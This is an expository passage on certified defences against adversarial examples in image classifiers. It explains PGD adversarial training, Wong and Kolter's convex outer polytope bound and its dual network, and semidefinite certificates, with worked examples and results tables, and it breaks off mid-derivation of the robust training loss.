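# Certified defences against adversarial examples: convex outer polytopes and distributionally robust training compared

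## Adversarial examples and what counts as a guarantee

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The model is usually an image classifier. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that recognises a picture of a panda but gives a wrong answer for a second picture that looks identical to the human eye. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first reported the effect in deep networks, and also found that a perturbation computed for one network can fool another trained on different data.

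A certified defence is a method of training or checking a network that yields a proof about what such changes can do. Two of the earliest appeared in late 2017. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, take all the outputs that a small change to one input can produce, enclose them in a larger, simpler set, and train the network on the worst point of that set. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, train against the worst shift of the whole data distribution that an adversary with a limited budget can cause. Both papers describe their guarantees as certificates of robustness, but the certificates prove different statements.

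### Classifiers and norm balls

A classifier takes an input $x$ (for an image, the list of its pixel values), computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. A loss function $L$ compares the scores with the correct label $y$ and returns a number that is small when the correct class scores well above the others. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the average loss over a set of labelled examples.

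Wong and Kolter work with networks of $k$ layers of the form

$$\hat z_{i+1}=W_i z_i+b_i,\qquad z_i=\max\{\hat z_i,0\},$$

where $z_1=x$ and $\hat z_k$ holds the class scores. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's values, and the ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative sum by zero. Such a network is linear in pieces, and the trouble lies at the joins. A small change to the input may switch some units on and others off, and with hundreds of units the possible combinations multiply.

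A proof of robustness must first specify what the attacker may do. The usual rule allows any input within distance ε of the original, a set called a norm ball of radius ε. The ℓ∞ norm limits the largest change to any pixel, and the ℓ2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 lets the attacker shift every pixel at once by a tenth of the range. The attacker also knows the whole network, including its weights (the "white-box" setting). There is a natural ceiling on ε, because an attacker who may move each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

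The norm ball is a stand-in for "looks the same", which nobody has managed to define formally, and a guarantee for the ball does not cover anything outside it. Wong and Kolter concede that the ball leaves out real attacks, such as specially made glasses that defeat face recognition, or plain rotations of the image. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in the survey *Adversarial Examples*, doubt that small changes matter much for security, since someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover it up. They think the small ball makes more sense as a test of robustness, for instance to sensor wear.

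### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

The natural aim is a network whose loss stays low even at the worst point of each ball. Mądry and colleagues write this as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the defender solves the outer minimisation. The expectation is over the data distribution $\mathcal D$, which the defender approximates in practice by averaging over a sample.

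Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had already proposed a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method. It computes how the loss responds to each pixel and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. They trained on the resulting images, which was the first adversarial training. Projected gradient descent (PGD), now the standard attack, takes many smaller steps:

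1. Start from a random point in the ball around $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move each pixel by a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the result has left the ball, project it back to the nearest point inside.
4. Repeat, and if time allows start again from other random points and keep the worst result.

For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3. Their training method runs this attack on each example, then updates the weights using the perturbed image in place of the original.

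"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested how well PGD finds the worst point by running it from 100,000 random starts around single images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better. As the paper acknowledges, this does not exclude an isolated point with a much higher loss. The measured accuracy also depends on the number of steps and starts. The same MNIST network had 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps from one start, and 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 starts.

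### Error from below and from above

For a fixed network, test set and ε, three error rates stand in a fixed order:

$$\text{error under PGD}\;\le\;\text{true worst-case error}\;\le\;\text{certified error}.$$

The left-hand inequality holds because whenever PGD succeeds, it has found an actual adversarial example, while a failure may only mean that the search stopped too early. Surviving one attack therefore doesn't prove that an example will survive the next. The certified error is the share of examples not certified to be classified correctly throughout the ball. Methods like Wong and Kolter's compute it by checking a larger set of outputs that includes every output the attacker can reach. If the correct class scores highest throughout this set, the example is safe. If another class scores higher at some output, that output may be one that no input in the ball produces, so a failed certificate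 does not prove vulnerability.

One would rather have the middle number, but Sinha and colleagues show that finding the worst perturbation of a ReLU network is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in all cases. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, nevertheless managed it for some small networks. Their solver gives an on/off variable to each ReLU whose state is uncertain within the ball, then searches the combinations. For MNIST networks that Wong and Kolter's method had trained at four different radii, they obtained:

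| ε | Error without attack | Error under PGD | True worst-case error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

On the 10,000 MNIST test images at ε = 0.1, PGD missed 27 images that have an adversarial example, and the certificate failed on 144 that have none. The gaps are much larger at ε = 0.4, where PGD understates the true error by almost ten percentage points and the certificate overstates it by more than thirteen.

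The certificate gives tighter bounds on these networks because they were trained with it. For an ordinarily trained network of the same design, at ε = 0.1, Wong and Kolter report 81.68% error under PGD and a certified error of 100%, which is a valid upper bound but an uninformative one, since no error rate can exceed 100%.

### Why researchers wanted proofs

By 2017 the field had a poor record with defences supported only by tests against known attacks. The best-known case is defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened class probabilities of an earlier network so that its output reacts less to small changes in the input. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that it withstood two established attacks. The same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explained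 why. Distillation inflates the inputs to the softmax, the final function that turns scores into probabilities, and this makes the unmodified attack fail. Carlini and Wagner shrank those inputs again, made two other minor changes, and got the misclassification they wanted on 96.4% of images. Their follow-up, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced three attacks that succeeded every time against defensive distillation, which had supposedly cut attack success from 95% to 0.5%.

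The same thing happened on a larger scale at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine accepted papers that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients. Such a defence leaves the attacker without a usable gradient, but the adversarial examples still exist. Their attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. For example, "thermometer encoding" turns each pixel value into a string of zeros and ones, which has no useful gradient. Its designers' attack left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with a smooth function when computing the gradient, and their attack reduced accuracy to zero.

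PGD training held up, with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same radius, so a defence can be good without a proof. But it is hard to tell which unproven defences are good, because the defender has to rule out every attack that could succeed. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, and other researchers began to assume that a defence without those signs was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that a defence can pass all five checks and still seem robust because its gradients are obfuscated. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues counted over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective.

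Certificates were attractive because a correct one ends this cycle for perturbations inside the ball. No future attack within that limit can push the error above the certified figure.

### A third certified defence

Athalye and colleagues left two ICLR papers out of their attacks because the papers included proofs. One was by Sinha and colleagues. The other, *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), handles networks with a single hidden layer. Its first version appeared shortly before Wong and Kolter's work.

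Let $f(x)$ be the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one, so that an attack succeeds when it makes $f$ positive. Their bound is a chain:

$$f(\tilde x)\;\le\; f(x)+\epsilon\max_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)}\|\nabla f(x')\|_1\;\le\; f_{\mathrm{QP}}(x)\;\le\; f_{\mathrm{SDP}}(x).$$

The first step adds up the slope of $f$ along the line from $x$ to the perturbed input $\tilde x$. Since no pixel moves by more than ε, $f$ can rise by at most ε times the largest ℓ1 norm of the gradient (the sum of its absolute entries) anywhere in the ball $B_\epsilon(x)$. The second step drops the link between the input and the hidden units. It lets each ReLU's slope, which is always 0 or 1, take any value from 0 to 1, whether or not some input would produce that combination of slopes. This leaves a quadratic maximisation that resembles a well-known NP-hard problem on graphs. The last step relaxes it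 to a semidefinite program, a convex problem that computers can solve exactly. The added term depends only on the weights, so one solution per pair of classes works for every input. It is also differentiable, so the network can be trained on it.

On MNIST at ε = 0.1, this gave a network with 4.2% ordinary error and a proof that no attack could raise its error above 35%. The PGD attack raised it to about 15%. Wong and Kolter's certified error of 5.82% is far lower, but it comes from a deeper, convolutional network. For a fairer comparison, they supplied a network of the same small design as the first, trained with their own method. Its certified error was 26% by their bound and 93% by the semidefinite one. On Raghunathan and colleagues' network, the semidefinite bound gave 35% and Wong and Kolter's gave 99%. A network's certified error can therefore vary greatly with the bound used, although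 its actual robustness is the same. Later in 2018, the same three researchers extended the semidefinite approach to arbitrary ReLU networks in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, and obtained meaningful guarantees for three networks that had not been trained with their bound.

Raghunathan and colleagues also gave a reason to train on an upper bound. Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so it may produce networks on which the attack works badly but the worst-case loss is still high. Looseness in an upper bound raises the objective, so training on one tends to produce networks for which the bound is tighter.

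### What a guarantee can be about

"Provably robust" leaves open which inputs the proof covers. There are four candidates:

- The training examples. The proof concerns the inputs the network learned from, and states that no change within the ball leads to a wrong answer on those that have a certificate.
- A labelled test set. The same calculation on held-out examples gives a certified error such as the 5.82% above. This is a proven fact about those 10,000 images. Extending it to other images takes a further, statistical argument.
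- The population. Here the statement concerns the expected loss on the distribution the data come from, including inputs that nobody has collected yet. It is about an average, and any single input may still fare badly.
- An unlabelled input met in use. Nobody has supplied the right answer, so a calculation can show at most that the network's prediction stays the same throughout the ball around that input. The prediction may be the same and wrong.

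In their abstract, Wong and Kolter promise robustness "on the training data" and a way to detect adversarial examples among unseen ones. Sinha and colleagues certify the population loss, under a different limit on the adversary. The comparison between the two methods depends on which of these guarantees each one proves.

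## Bounding a network's worst case with a convex outer polytope

Wong and Kolter certify one labelled input at a time. For an image $x$ with correct class $y^\star$, the margin over a rival class is the correct class's score minus the rival's. An attacker who wants the rival to win needs an input in the ball with a negative margin, so no attack can succeed if the smallest margin in the ball is positive for every rival. Finding that smallest margin exactly is NP-hard, but a positive lower bound on it is enough to prove safety. Wong and Kolter compute a lower bound with a modified backward pass through the network.

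### The adversarial polytope

The adversarial polytope is the set of all final-layer outputs that the attacker can reach:

$$\mathcal Z_\epsilon(x)=\{f_\theta(x+\Delta):\|\Delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon\}.$$

The name is a little loose, because polytopes are normally convex and this set usually isn't. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Within a region of inputs where no ReLU switches, the network is linear, so the outputs from that region form a convex polytope. The whole set is a union of these polytopes, joined where some ReLU switches, and the union may not be convex.

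Even with one input and two ReLU units, the set of reachable outputs may not be convex. Let $x$ range from −1 to 1, and let the outputs be $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ and $\mathrm{relu}(-x)$. At most one of them is positive for any $x$, so the reachable pairs form an L from (0, 1) down to (0, 0) and across to (1, 0). The point (½, ½) is halfway between the two ends, but no $x$ produces it.

The bend matters because minimising a linear function over a convex polytope is a linear program (LP), which computers solve quickly, whereas a solver may have to go through a union of pieces one by one. Integer programming does this exactly for small networks. Wong and Kolter instead minimise the margin over a larger convex set $\tilde{\mathcal Z}_\epsilon(x)$ that contains the whole adversarial polytope, so the minimum they find cannot be higher than the true one.

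Filling in the bend does not in itself loosen the bound. A linear function on a filled triangle takes its minimum at a corner, and the attacker can reach all three corners of the L. In general, a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the smallest convex set containing it. Computing the smallest convex set around the final outputs would therefore give an exact bound. But *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) points out that finding the tightest relaxation of an entire network is no easier than the original problem. Most methods therefore relax small parts of the network, such as single units, which gives a somewhat larger set.

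### Three inequalities for an unstable ReLU

Suppose that, for every input in the ball, the value $\hat z$ entering a ReLU lies between known numbers $l$ and $u$. If $u\le 0$, the unit is always off and its output is $z=0$. If $l\ge 0$, it is always on and $z=\hat z$. Both are linear equations and need no approximation. The remaining case, $l<0<u$, is an unstable ReLU. Its graph runs flat from $(l,0)$ to $(0,0)$ and then rises to $(u,u)$. Wong and Kolter replace the graph with three inequalities:

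$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge\hat z,\qquad z\le\frac{u(\hat z-l)}{u-l}.$$

Together the inequalities describe the triangle with corners $(l,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(u,u)$. The boundary of the last inequality is the chord joining the ends of the graph. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) prove in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that no smaller convex set contains the graph, so the triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a ReLU on its own.

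The triangle is tallest at $\hat z=0$, where the true output is 0 but the chord allows any value up to $-ul/(u-l)$. This bound is ½ when $l=-1$ and $u=1$, but only about 0.09 when $l=-0.1$ and $u=1$, so a unit that rarely switches off adds little slack.

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, had already used the triangle's three inequalities inside an exact solver, which searches through the on/off states of the units. The relaxation lets that solver discard many combinations of states without trying them. Wong and Kolter keep the relaxation but drop the search, which makes the answer inexact but fast enough to compute repeatedly during training.

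### The linear program

Let $c$ be the vector with 1 at the correct class, −1 at the rival and 0 elsewhere, so that $c^\top\hat z_k$ is the margin. In layer $i$, let $\mathcal I_i^-$, $\mathcal I_i^+$ and $\mathcal I_i$ be the sets of units that are always off, always on and unstable. The relaxed problem is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & c^\top\hat z_k\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x-\epsilon\le z_1\le x+\epsilon,\\
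& \hat z_{i+1}=W_iz_i+b_i,\\
& z_{i,j}=0 \ \text{ for } j\in\mathcal I_i^-,\qquad z_{i,j}=\hat z_{i,j}\ \text{ for } j\in\mathcal I_i^+,\\
& z_{i,j}\ge 0,\quad z_{i,j}\ge\hat z_{i,j},\quad (u_{i,j}-l_{i,j})z_{i,j}\le u_{i,j}(\hat z_{i,j}-l_{i,j})\ \text{ for } j\in\mathcal I_i.
\end{aligned}
$$

The objective and constraints are all linear. The variables are the perturbed image and the value of every unit. Each unit must follow the network's equations exactly, except that an unstable unit can take any output inside the triangle. If the minimum margin between the true class and every rival is positive, the example is safe.

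Solving the program exactly takes too much computation to do at every step of training. The program has a variable for every activation in the network, and the defender needs a separate program for each example and each rival class. Salman and colleagues solved such programs exactly, along with further ones to find the best $l$ and $u$ for each unit. Their experiments, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks of modest size, took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

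### Why an unsolved dual problem still gives a proof

Every linear minimisation problem has a companion maximisation problem, called its dual. By the weak duality theorem, any point that satisfies the dual's constraints has a value no higher than the minimum of the original problem. Evaluating any such point therefore gives a valid lower bound without solving either problem. A poor choice of point makes the bound looser, but it remains valid. By contrast, a feasible but suboptimal point in the original problem has a value above the minimum, so it can't be used to prove safety.

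Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, derive the dual one layer at a time, and the argument is short enough to follow in full. Attach a vector of multipliers $\nu_{i+1}$ to each equation $\hat z_{i+1}=W_iz_i+b_i$, and add the products to the objective:

$$c^\top\hat z_k+\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\nu_{i+1}^\top\big(\hat z_{i+1}-W_iz_i-b_i\big).$$

Wherever the equations hold, the added terms are zero and the objective is unchanged. Now remove the equations from the constraints. This gives the minimiser more freedom, so the minimum can only fall, and the result is a lower bound for any choice of multipliers. It also separates the layers. With the shorthand $\hat\nu_i=W_i^\top\nu_{i+1}$, the expression falls apart into pieces that one can minimise independently:

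- The scores contribute $(c+\nu_k)^\top\hat z_k$. Nothing restricts $\hat z_k$ any more, so this piece is unbounded below unless $\nu_k=-c$.
- The biases contribute the constant $-\sum_i\nu_{i+1}^\top b_i$.
- The input contributes $-\hat\nu_1^\top z_1$. The worst $z_1$ moves each pixel by ε in the direction that makes this smaller, which gives $-x^\top\hat\nu_1-\epsilon\|\hat\nu_1\|_1$.
- Each hidden unit contributes $\nu\hat z-\hat\nu z$, minimised over the pairs $(\hat z,z)$ that its constraints allow.

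A unit that is always off has $z=0$, so setting $\nu=0$ makes its contribution zero. A unit that is always on has $z=\hat z$, so setting $\nu=\hat\nu$ does the same. For an unstable unit, the minimum over the triangle is at a corner. Its contribution is $l\nu$ at $(l,0)$, zero at $(0,0)$ and $u(\nu-\hat\nu)$ at $(u,u)$.

If $\hat\nu>0$, raising $\nu$ lowers the value at $(l,0)$ and raises the value at $(u,u)$, so the best choice makes them equal. Solving $l\nu=u(\nu-\hat\nu)$ gives $\nu=\frac{u}{u-l}\hat\nu$, and the unit then contributes $l\nu$, which is negative. If $\hat\nu\le 0$, choosing $\nu=\alpha\hat\nu$ with any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 keeps all three corner values nonnegative, and the unit contributes zero.

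### The dual network and its objective

These choices fix all the multipliers, starting from the scores and working back to the pixels. The recursion is

$$
\nu_k=-c,\qquad \hat\nu_i=W_i^\top\nu_{i+1},\qquad
\nu_{i,j}=d_{i,j}\,\hat\nu_{i,j}.
$$

The slope $d_{i,j}$ is 0 for a unit that is always off and 1 for one that is always on. For an unstable unit it is $u_{i,j}/(u_{i,j}-l_{i,j})$ if $\hat\nu_{i,j}$ is positive, and $\alpha_{i,j}$ otherwise. Wong and Kolter call this the dual network. It is nearly the same computation as backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients in a neural network. Backpropagation also multiplies by the transposed weights layer by layer, and multiplies by 1 at a unit that is on and by 0 at one that is off. The dual network does this for stable units and uses a slope between 0 and 1 for unstable ones. Adding up the pieces, with $[a]_+$ short for $\max(a,0)$,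 gives the bound:

$$J_\epsilon(x,\nu)=-\Big(x^\top\hat\nu_1+\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}b_i^\top\nu_{i+1}\Big)-\epsilon\|\hat\nu_1\|_1+\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{unstable}}l_{i,j}[\nu_{i,j}]_+.$$

If no unit is unstable, the bias term and $-x^\top\hat\nu_1$ add up to the margin on the unperturbed image. The term $\epsilon\|\hat\nu_1\|_1$ is then the most that an attacker could subtract from the margin, because $-\hat\nu_1$ is the gradient of the margin with respect to the pixels. The last sum comes from the relaxation. Each unstable unit with positive $\hat\nu$ adds $l\nu=\frac{ul}{u-l}\hat\nu$, which is the negative of its triangle's height at zero, multiplied by $\hat\nu$. Without unstable units, this sum is zero and $J$ equals the true minimum.

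Salman and colleagues also show how to interpret $J$ without duality. They replace each unstable ReLU with a single straight line. They use the chord where a larger output would lower the margin, and the line $\alpha\hat z$, which lies on or below the ReLU for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, where a smaller output would lower it. Substituting these lines from the last layer back to the first gives one linear function of the input that lies below the margin throughout the ball. $J$ is the minimum of that function over the ball.

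Only the free slopes $\alpha_{i,j}$ remain to be optimised. Wong and Kolter instead fix them at $\alpha=u/(u-l)$, the slope of the chord. The rule for an unstable unit is then $\nu=\frac{u}{u-l}\hat\nu$ whatever the sign of $\hat\nu$, so the whole backward pass is linear. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) independently introduced the same bound under the name Fast-Lin. A method's certified radius is the radius of the largest ball it can prove safe. On the paper's larger networks, the certified radii from Fast-Lin and a companion algorithm were usually within about 10% of those from methods that solve linear programs, and the two algorithms ran between 33 and 14,000 times faster.

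Later verifiers do tune the slopes. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adjusts them by gradient steps on a GPU. For fixed $l$ and $u$, the best slopes give exactly the linear program's bound. The method can also give a tighter bound than a linear program with fixed $l$ and $u$, because better slopes in the earlier layers narrow the range between $l$ and $u$, which shrinks the triangles.

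### Computing l and u layer by layer

So far $l$ and $u$ have been known numbers. In fact they need bounds of their own, because each is the smallest or largest value that a hidden unit's input can take over the ball. But $J$ bounds any linear function of a network's last layer, and nothing prevents one from cutting the network off early and treating a hidden layer as the last. The calculation proceeds forwards:

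1. The inputs to the first hidden layer are linear in $x$, so their range is exact. For a unit with weight row $w$ and bias $b$, it is $w^\top x+b\pm\epsilon\|w\|_1$.
2. Use these ranges to sort the layer's units into always off, always on and unstable.
3. For each unit in the next layer, run the dual recursion with $c$ picking out that unit's input. The resulting $J$ is its $l$. Running it with $-c$ and reversing the sign of the result gives $u$.
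4. Repeat until the class scores.

The fixed choice of α saves work in the third step. Since the backward pass is linear, replacing $c$ by $-c$ only reverses the sign of every $\nu$, and one pass yields both numbers:

$$
\begin{aligned}
l&=-\sum_i\nu_{i+1}^\top b_i-x^\top\hat\nu_1-\epsilon\|\hat\nu_1\|_1+\sum_{i,j}l_{i,j}[\nu_{i,j}]_+,\\
u&=-\sum_i\nu_{i+1}^\top b_i-x^\top\hat\nu_1+\epsilon\|\hat\nu_1\|_1-\sum_{i,j}l_{i,j}[-\nu_{i,j}]_+.
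\end{aligned}
$$

The sums run over the layers and unstable units below the one in question.

A single backward pass is enough for the final margin, but computing the ranges requires sending a separate vector through the network for every input dimension and every unstable unit. Wong and Kolter acknowledge that this step scales worst. According to Wong and colleagues, the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of hidden units, so they estimate the computationally intensive terms with random projections when training large networks.

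Using intervals throughout would take less computation. This method records the lowest and highest value of each unit, assumes that the next layer may receive any combination of values in those ranges, and repeats this for each layer. Ehlers starts from such intervals and then tightens them by solving two linear programs per unit. Wong and Kolter show how loose plain intervals can be. On a random network with two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 units and two outputs, at ε = 0.05, the first output actually varies between 1.81 and 1.85. The convex outer set follows this range closely, while the intervals give −11.68 to 13.47. An interval calculation ignores that the same small change in the input drives all the units. The outer set also gets looser as ε grows, because more units become unstable and each triangle gets larger.

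### Other norms

If the attacker's limit is a different norm, only the term $\epsilon\|\hat\nu_1\|_1$ changes. It came from asking how far the best allowed perturbation can push a linear function, and for a general norm the answer is ε times the dual norm,

$$\|v\|_*=\max_{\|\delta\|\le 1}v^\top\delta.$$

The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, and the ℓ2 norm is its own dual. An ℓ2 certificate therefore uses $\epsilon\|\hat\nu_1\|_2$, both in $J$ and when computing $l$ and $u$.

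The proof is just as valid for an ℓ2 ball, but the bound may be looser. An example is the function $-\mathrm{relu}(x_1)-\mathrm{relu}(x_2)$ around the origin with ε = 1. In the ℓ∞ ball, which is a square, $J$ gives −2, which is exact because the attacker can choose the corner (1, 1). In the ℓ2 ball, which is a disc, the true minimum is −√2, or about −1.41, while $J$ gives $-1-\tfrac{\sqrt2}{2}$, or about −1.71. Each unit's input still ranges from −1 to 1, and two separate ranges describe a square, so the triangles allow for corners that the disc excludes. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) analyses this case in $n$ dimensions and finds that the linear bounds can be looser by a factor of up to $\sqrt n$, which could be large for images with hundreds or thousands of pixels.

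### The condition that certifies an example

Everything is now in place for the certificate. Compute $l$ and $u$ for all hidden units, then run the dual network once for each rival class. If $J\ge 0$ for every rival, then by the chain

$$J\;\le\;\text{minimum of the linear program}\;\le\;\text{true smallest margin},$$

no input within ε of $x$ gives any rival a higher score than the correct class. (At exactly zero a tie is still possible. Wong and Kolter count it as safe.) A negative $J$ is inconclusive, since the bound may just be too loose. The same $J$ can also replace the margin in the training loss, or check an unlabelled input if the predicted class stands in for the correct one.

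### Two small networks by hand

Networks with one input and two hidden units show how well the relaxation can work and how it fails. In each network, $x=0$ and ε = 1, so the attacker can choose any input from −1 to 1. The single output is the margin, so $c=1$. Each hidden unit receives $x$ or $-x$, so $l=-1$ and $u=1$ for both. The chord is $(\hat z+1)/2$, and the slopes $u/(u-l)$ and α are both ½.

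**(a) Margin $b-\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(-x)$.** The two ReLUs add up to $|x|$, so the true minimum is $b-1$, at $x=1$ or $x=-1$. Interval bounds allow both units to output 1 at once, which gives $b-2$. In the linear program, the chords cap the outputs at $(x+1)/2$ and $(-x+1)/2$. These caps sum to 1 for every $x$, so the polytope bound is $b-1$, which is exact.

The dual network reaches the same number:

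- The output weights are $(-1,-1)$ and $\nu_3=-1$, so $\hat\nu_2=(1,1)$.
- Both entries are positive, and the slope ½ gives $\nu_2=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$.
- The input weights are $(1,-1)$, so $\hat\nu_1=\tfrac12-\tfrac12=0$.
- In $J$, the bias term is $b$, the two input terms are zero, and each unit contributes $l\nu=-\tfrac12$. Hence $J=b-1$.

**(b) Margin $b-\mathrm{relu}(x)+\mathrm{relu}(x)$, with two separate units.** The units cancel, so the true margin is always $b$. Interval bounds allow the subtracted unit to output 1 while the added one outputs 0, which gives $b-1$. In the linear program, the subtracted unit can be as high as the chord and the added unit as low as the ReLU, so the lowest margin at each $x$ is $b-(x+1)/2+\max(x,0)$. This is smallest at $x=0$, where it equals $b-\tfrac12$.

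For the dual network:

- The output weights are now $(-1,1)$, so $\hat\nu_2=(1,-1)$.
- The positive entry takes the slope ½ and the negative one takes α, which gives $\nu_2=(\tfrac12,-\alpha)$, or $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ with the fixed choice.
- Both input weights are 1, so $\hat\nu_1=\tfrac12-\tfrac12=0$.
- The bias term is $b$, the subtracted unit contributes $-\tfrac12$ and the added unit contributes nothing. Hence $J=b-\tfrac12$.

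| Margin | True minimum | Linear program | $J$ | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) $b-\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(-x)$ | $b-1$ | $b-1$ | $b-1$ | $b-2$ |
| (b) $b-\mathrm{relu}(x)+\mathrm{relu}(x)$ | $b$ | $b-\tfrac12$ | $b-\tfrac12$ | $b-1$ |

With $b=1.5$, network (a) is safe. The dual bound $J=0.5$ certifies this, but the interval bound of −0.5 does not. The difference would matter more if this output fed another ReLU. With the dual range of 0.5 to 1.5, that ReLU is always on and adds no slack, whereas with the interval range of −0.5 to 1.5 it counts as unstable and has to be relaxed to a triangle.

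### Where the looseness comes from

Network (b) with $b=0.3$ has a margin of 0.3 at every input, so no attack on it can work. It still gets no certificate, because $J$ is −0.2. Merging the two identical units into one makes their output weights cancel, and the network then gets a certificate. Whether an example can be certified therefore depends on how the network computes its function as well as on the function itself.

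Plotting one hidden unit's output against the other's shows where the relaxation is loose. In (a) the reachable pairs form the L from earlier, and the relaxation fills it in to make the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). This is the smallest convex set containing the L, so no convex relaxation could be tighter. In (b) both units have the same output, so the reachable pairs form the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The diagonal is already convex, but the relaxation widens it to a kite with corners (0, 0), (½, 0), (1, 1) and (0, ½), and the linear program's solution is (½, 0). At that point both units receive an input of zero but have different outputs. The relaxation allows this because each output is within its own unit's triangle and no constraint requires the two outputs to be equal.

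The relaxation preserves the dependence of both inputs on the same $x$, which makes (a) exact, but it loses the connection between the outputs once the inputs are fixed. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, describe this as the defining weakness of methods that relax one unit at a time. They cite a result that the triangle relaxation cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers, which makes the weakness look hard to avoid.

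For a general slope α, the bound in (b) is $b-\tfrac12-|\tfrac12-\alpha|$, which is largest at Wong and Kolter's choice of α = ½. At α = 0 or α = 1 it drops to $b-1$, no better than the interval bound.

On real networks, both the triangles and the untuned dual solution loosen the bound. Salman and colleagues measured by how much, using MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units and ε = 0.1. For a network trained against PGD, $J$ gave a certified error of 71.34%, and solving every linear program exactly reduced this to 61.59%. An integer-programming solver, which uses no relaxation in its final answer, proved that the true worst-case error was at most 34.37%. So the triangles caused most of the excess, and the untuned dual solution added only about ten points. For a network of the same design trained on Wong and Kolter's bound, $J$ gave 18.32% and the exact linear programs 17.24%,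 against a true worst-case error of 14.45%. Wong and Kolter saw the same pattern in their own MNIST classifier, where $J$ came very close to the exact linear program after robust training but not after ordinary training.

One way to tighten the triangle relaxation is to add constraints that cover several units together. In (b), requiring the subtracted unit's output to be no larger than the added unit's would alone close the gap. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* instead derives stronger inequalities for single units. This improves verification on many networks, but it could not help in (b), where each unit has one input and the triangle is already the smallest convex set.

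Joint constraints for every group of units require a lot of computation, so Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, add them only for a few units selected by a heuristic and keep the ordinary relaxation with tunable α for the rest. With this method, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more robustness queries on fully connected MNIST networks than its standard version, in 17% less time. Mao and colleagues prove that even the best joint relaxation of each layer can't make the bound exact for all networks, because an error that doesn't affect the bound in the last layer can make it inexact when more layers follow.

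## Training a network on the polytope bound

The polytope bound is of little use on a network trained without it. Locus Lab (2019), the research group behind the method, illustrates this in a blog post with twelve labelled points in the plane. An ordinary network with one hidden layer of 100 units classified all twelve correctly, but the linear program certified only eight. The balls around three of the other four cross the decision boundary, so no certificate is possible for them. The last point is safe, but the relaxation is too loose to prove it. Wong and Kolter therefore put the bound into the training loss, so that training favours weights for which the bound is good.

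### The robust loss

The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which depends only on the margins. If $m_r$ is the margin of the correct class over rival $r$, the loss is

$$L=\log\Big(1+\sum_{r}e^{-m_r}\Big).$$

A smaller margin always means a larger loss. No input in the ball can bring $m_r$ below its lower bound $J_r$, so replacing every margin by its bound gives

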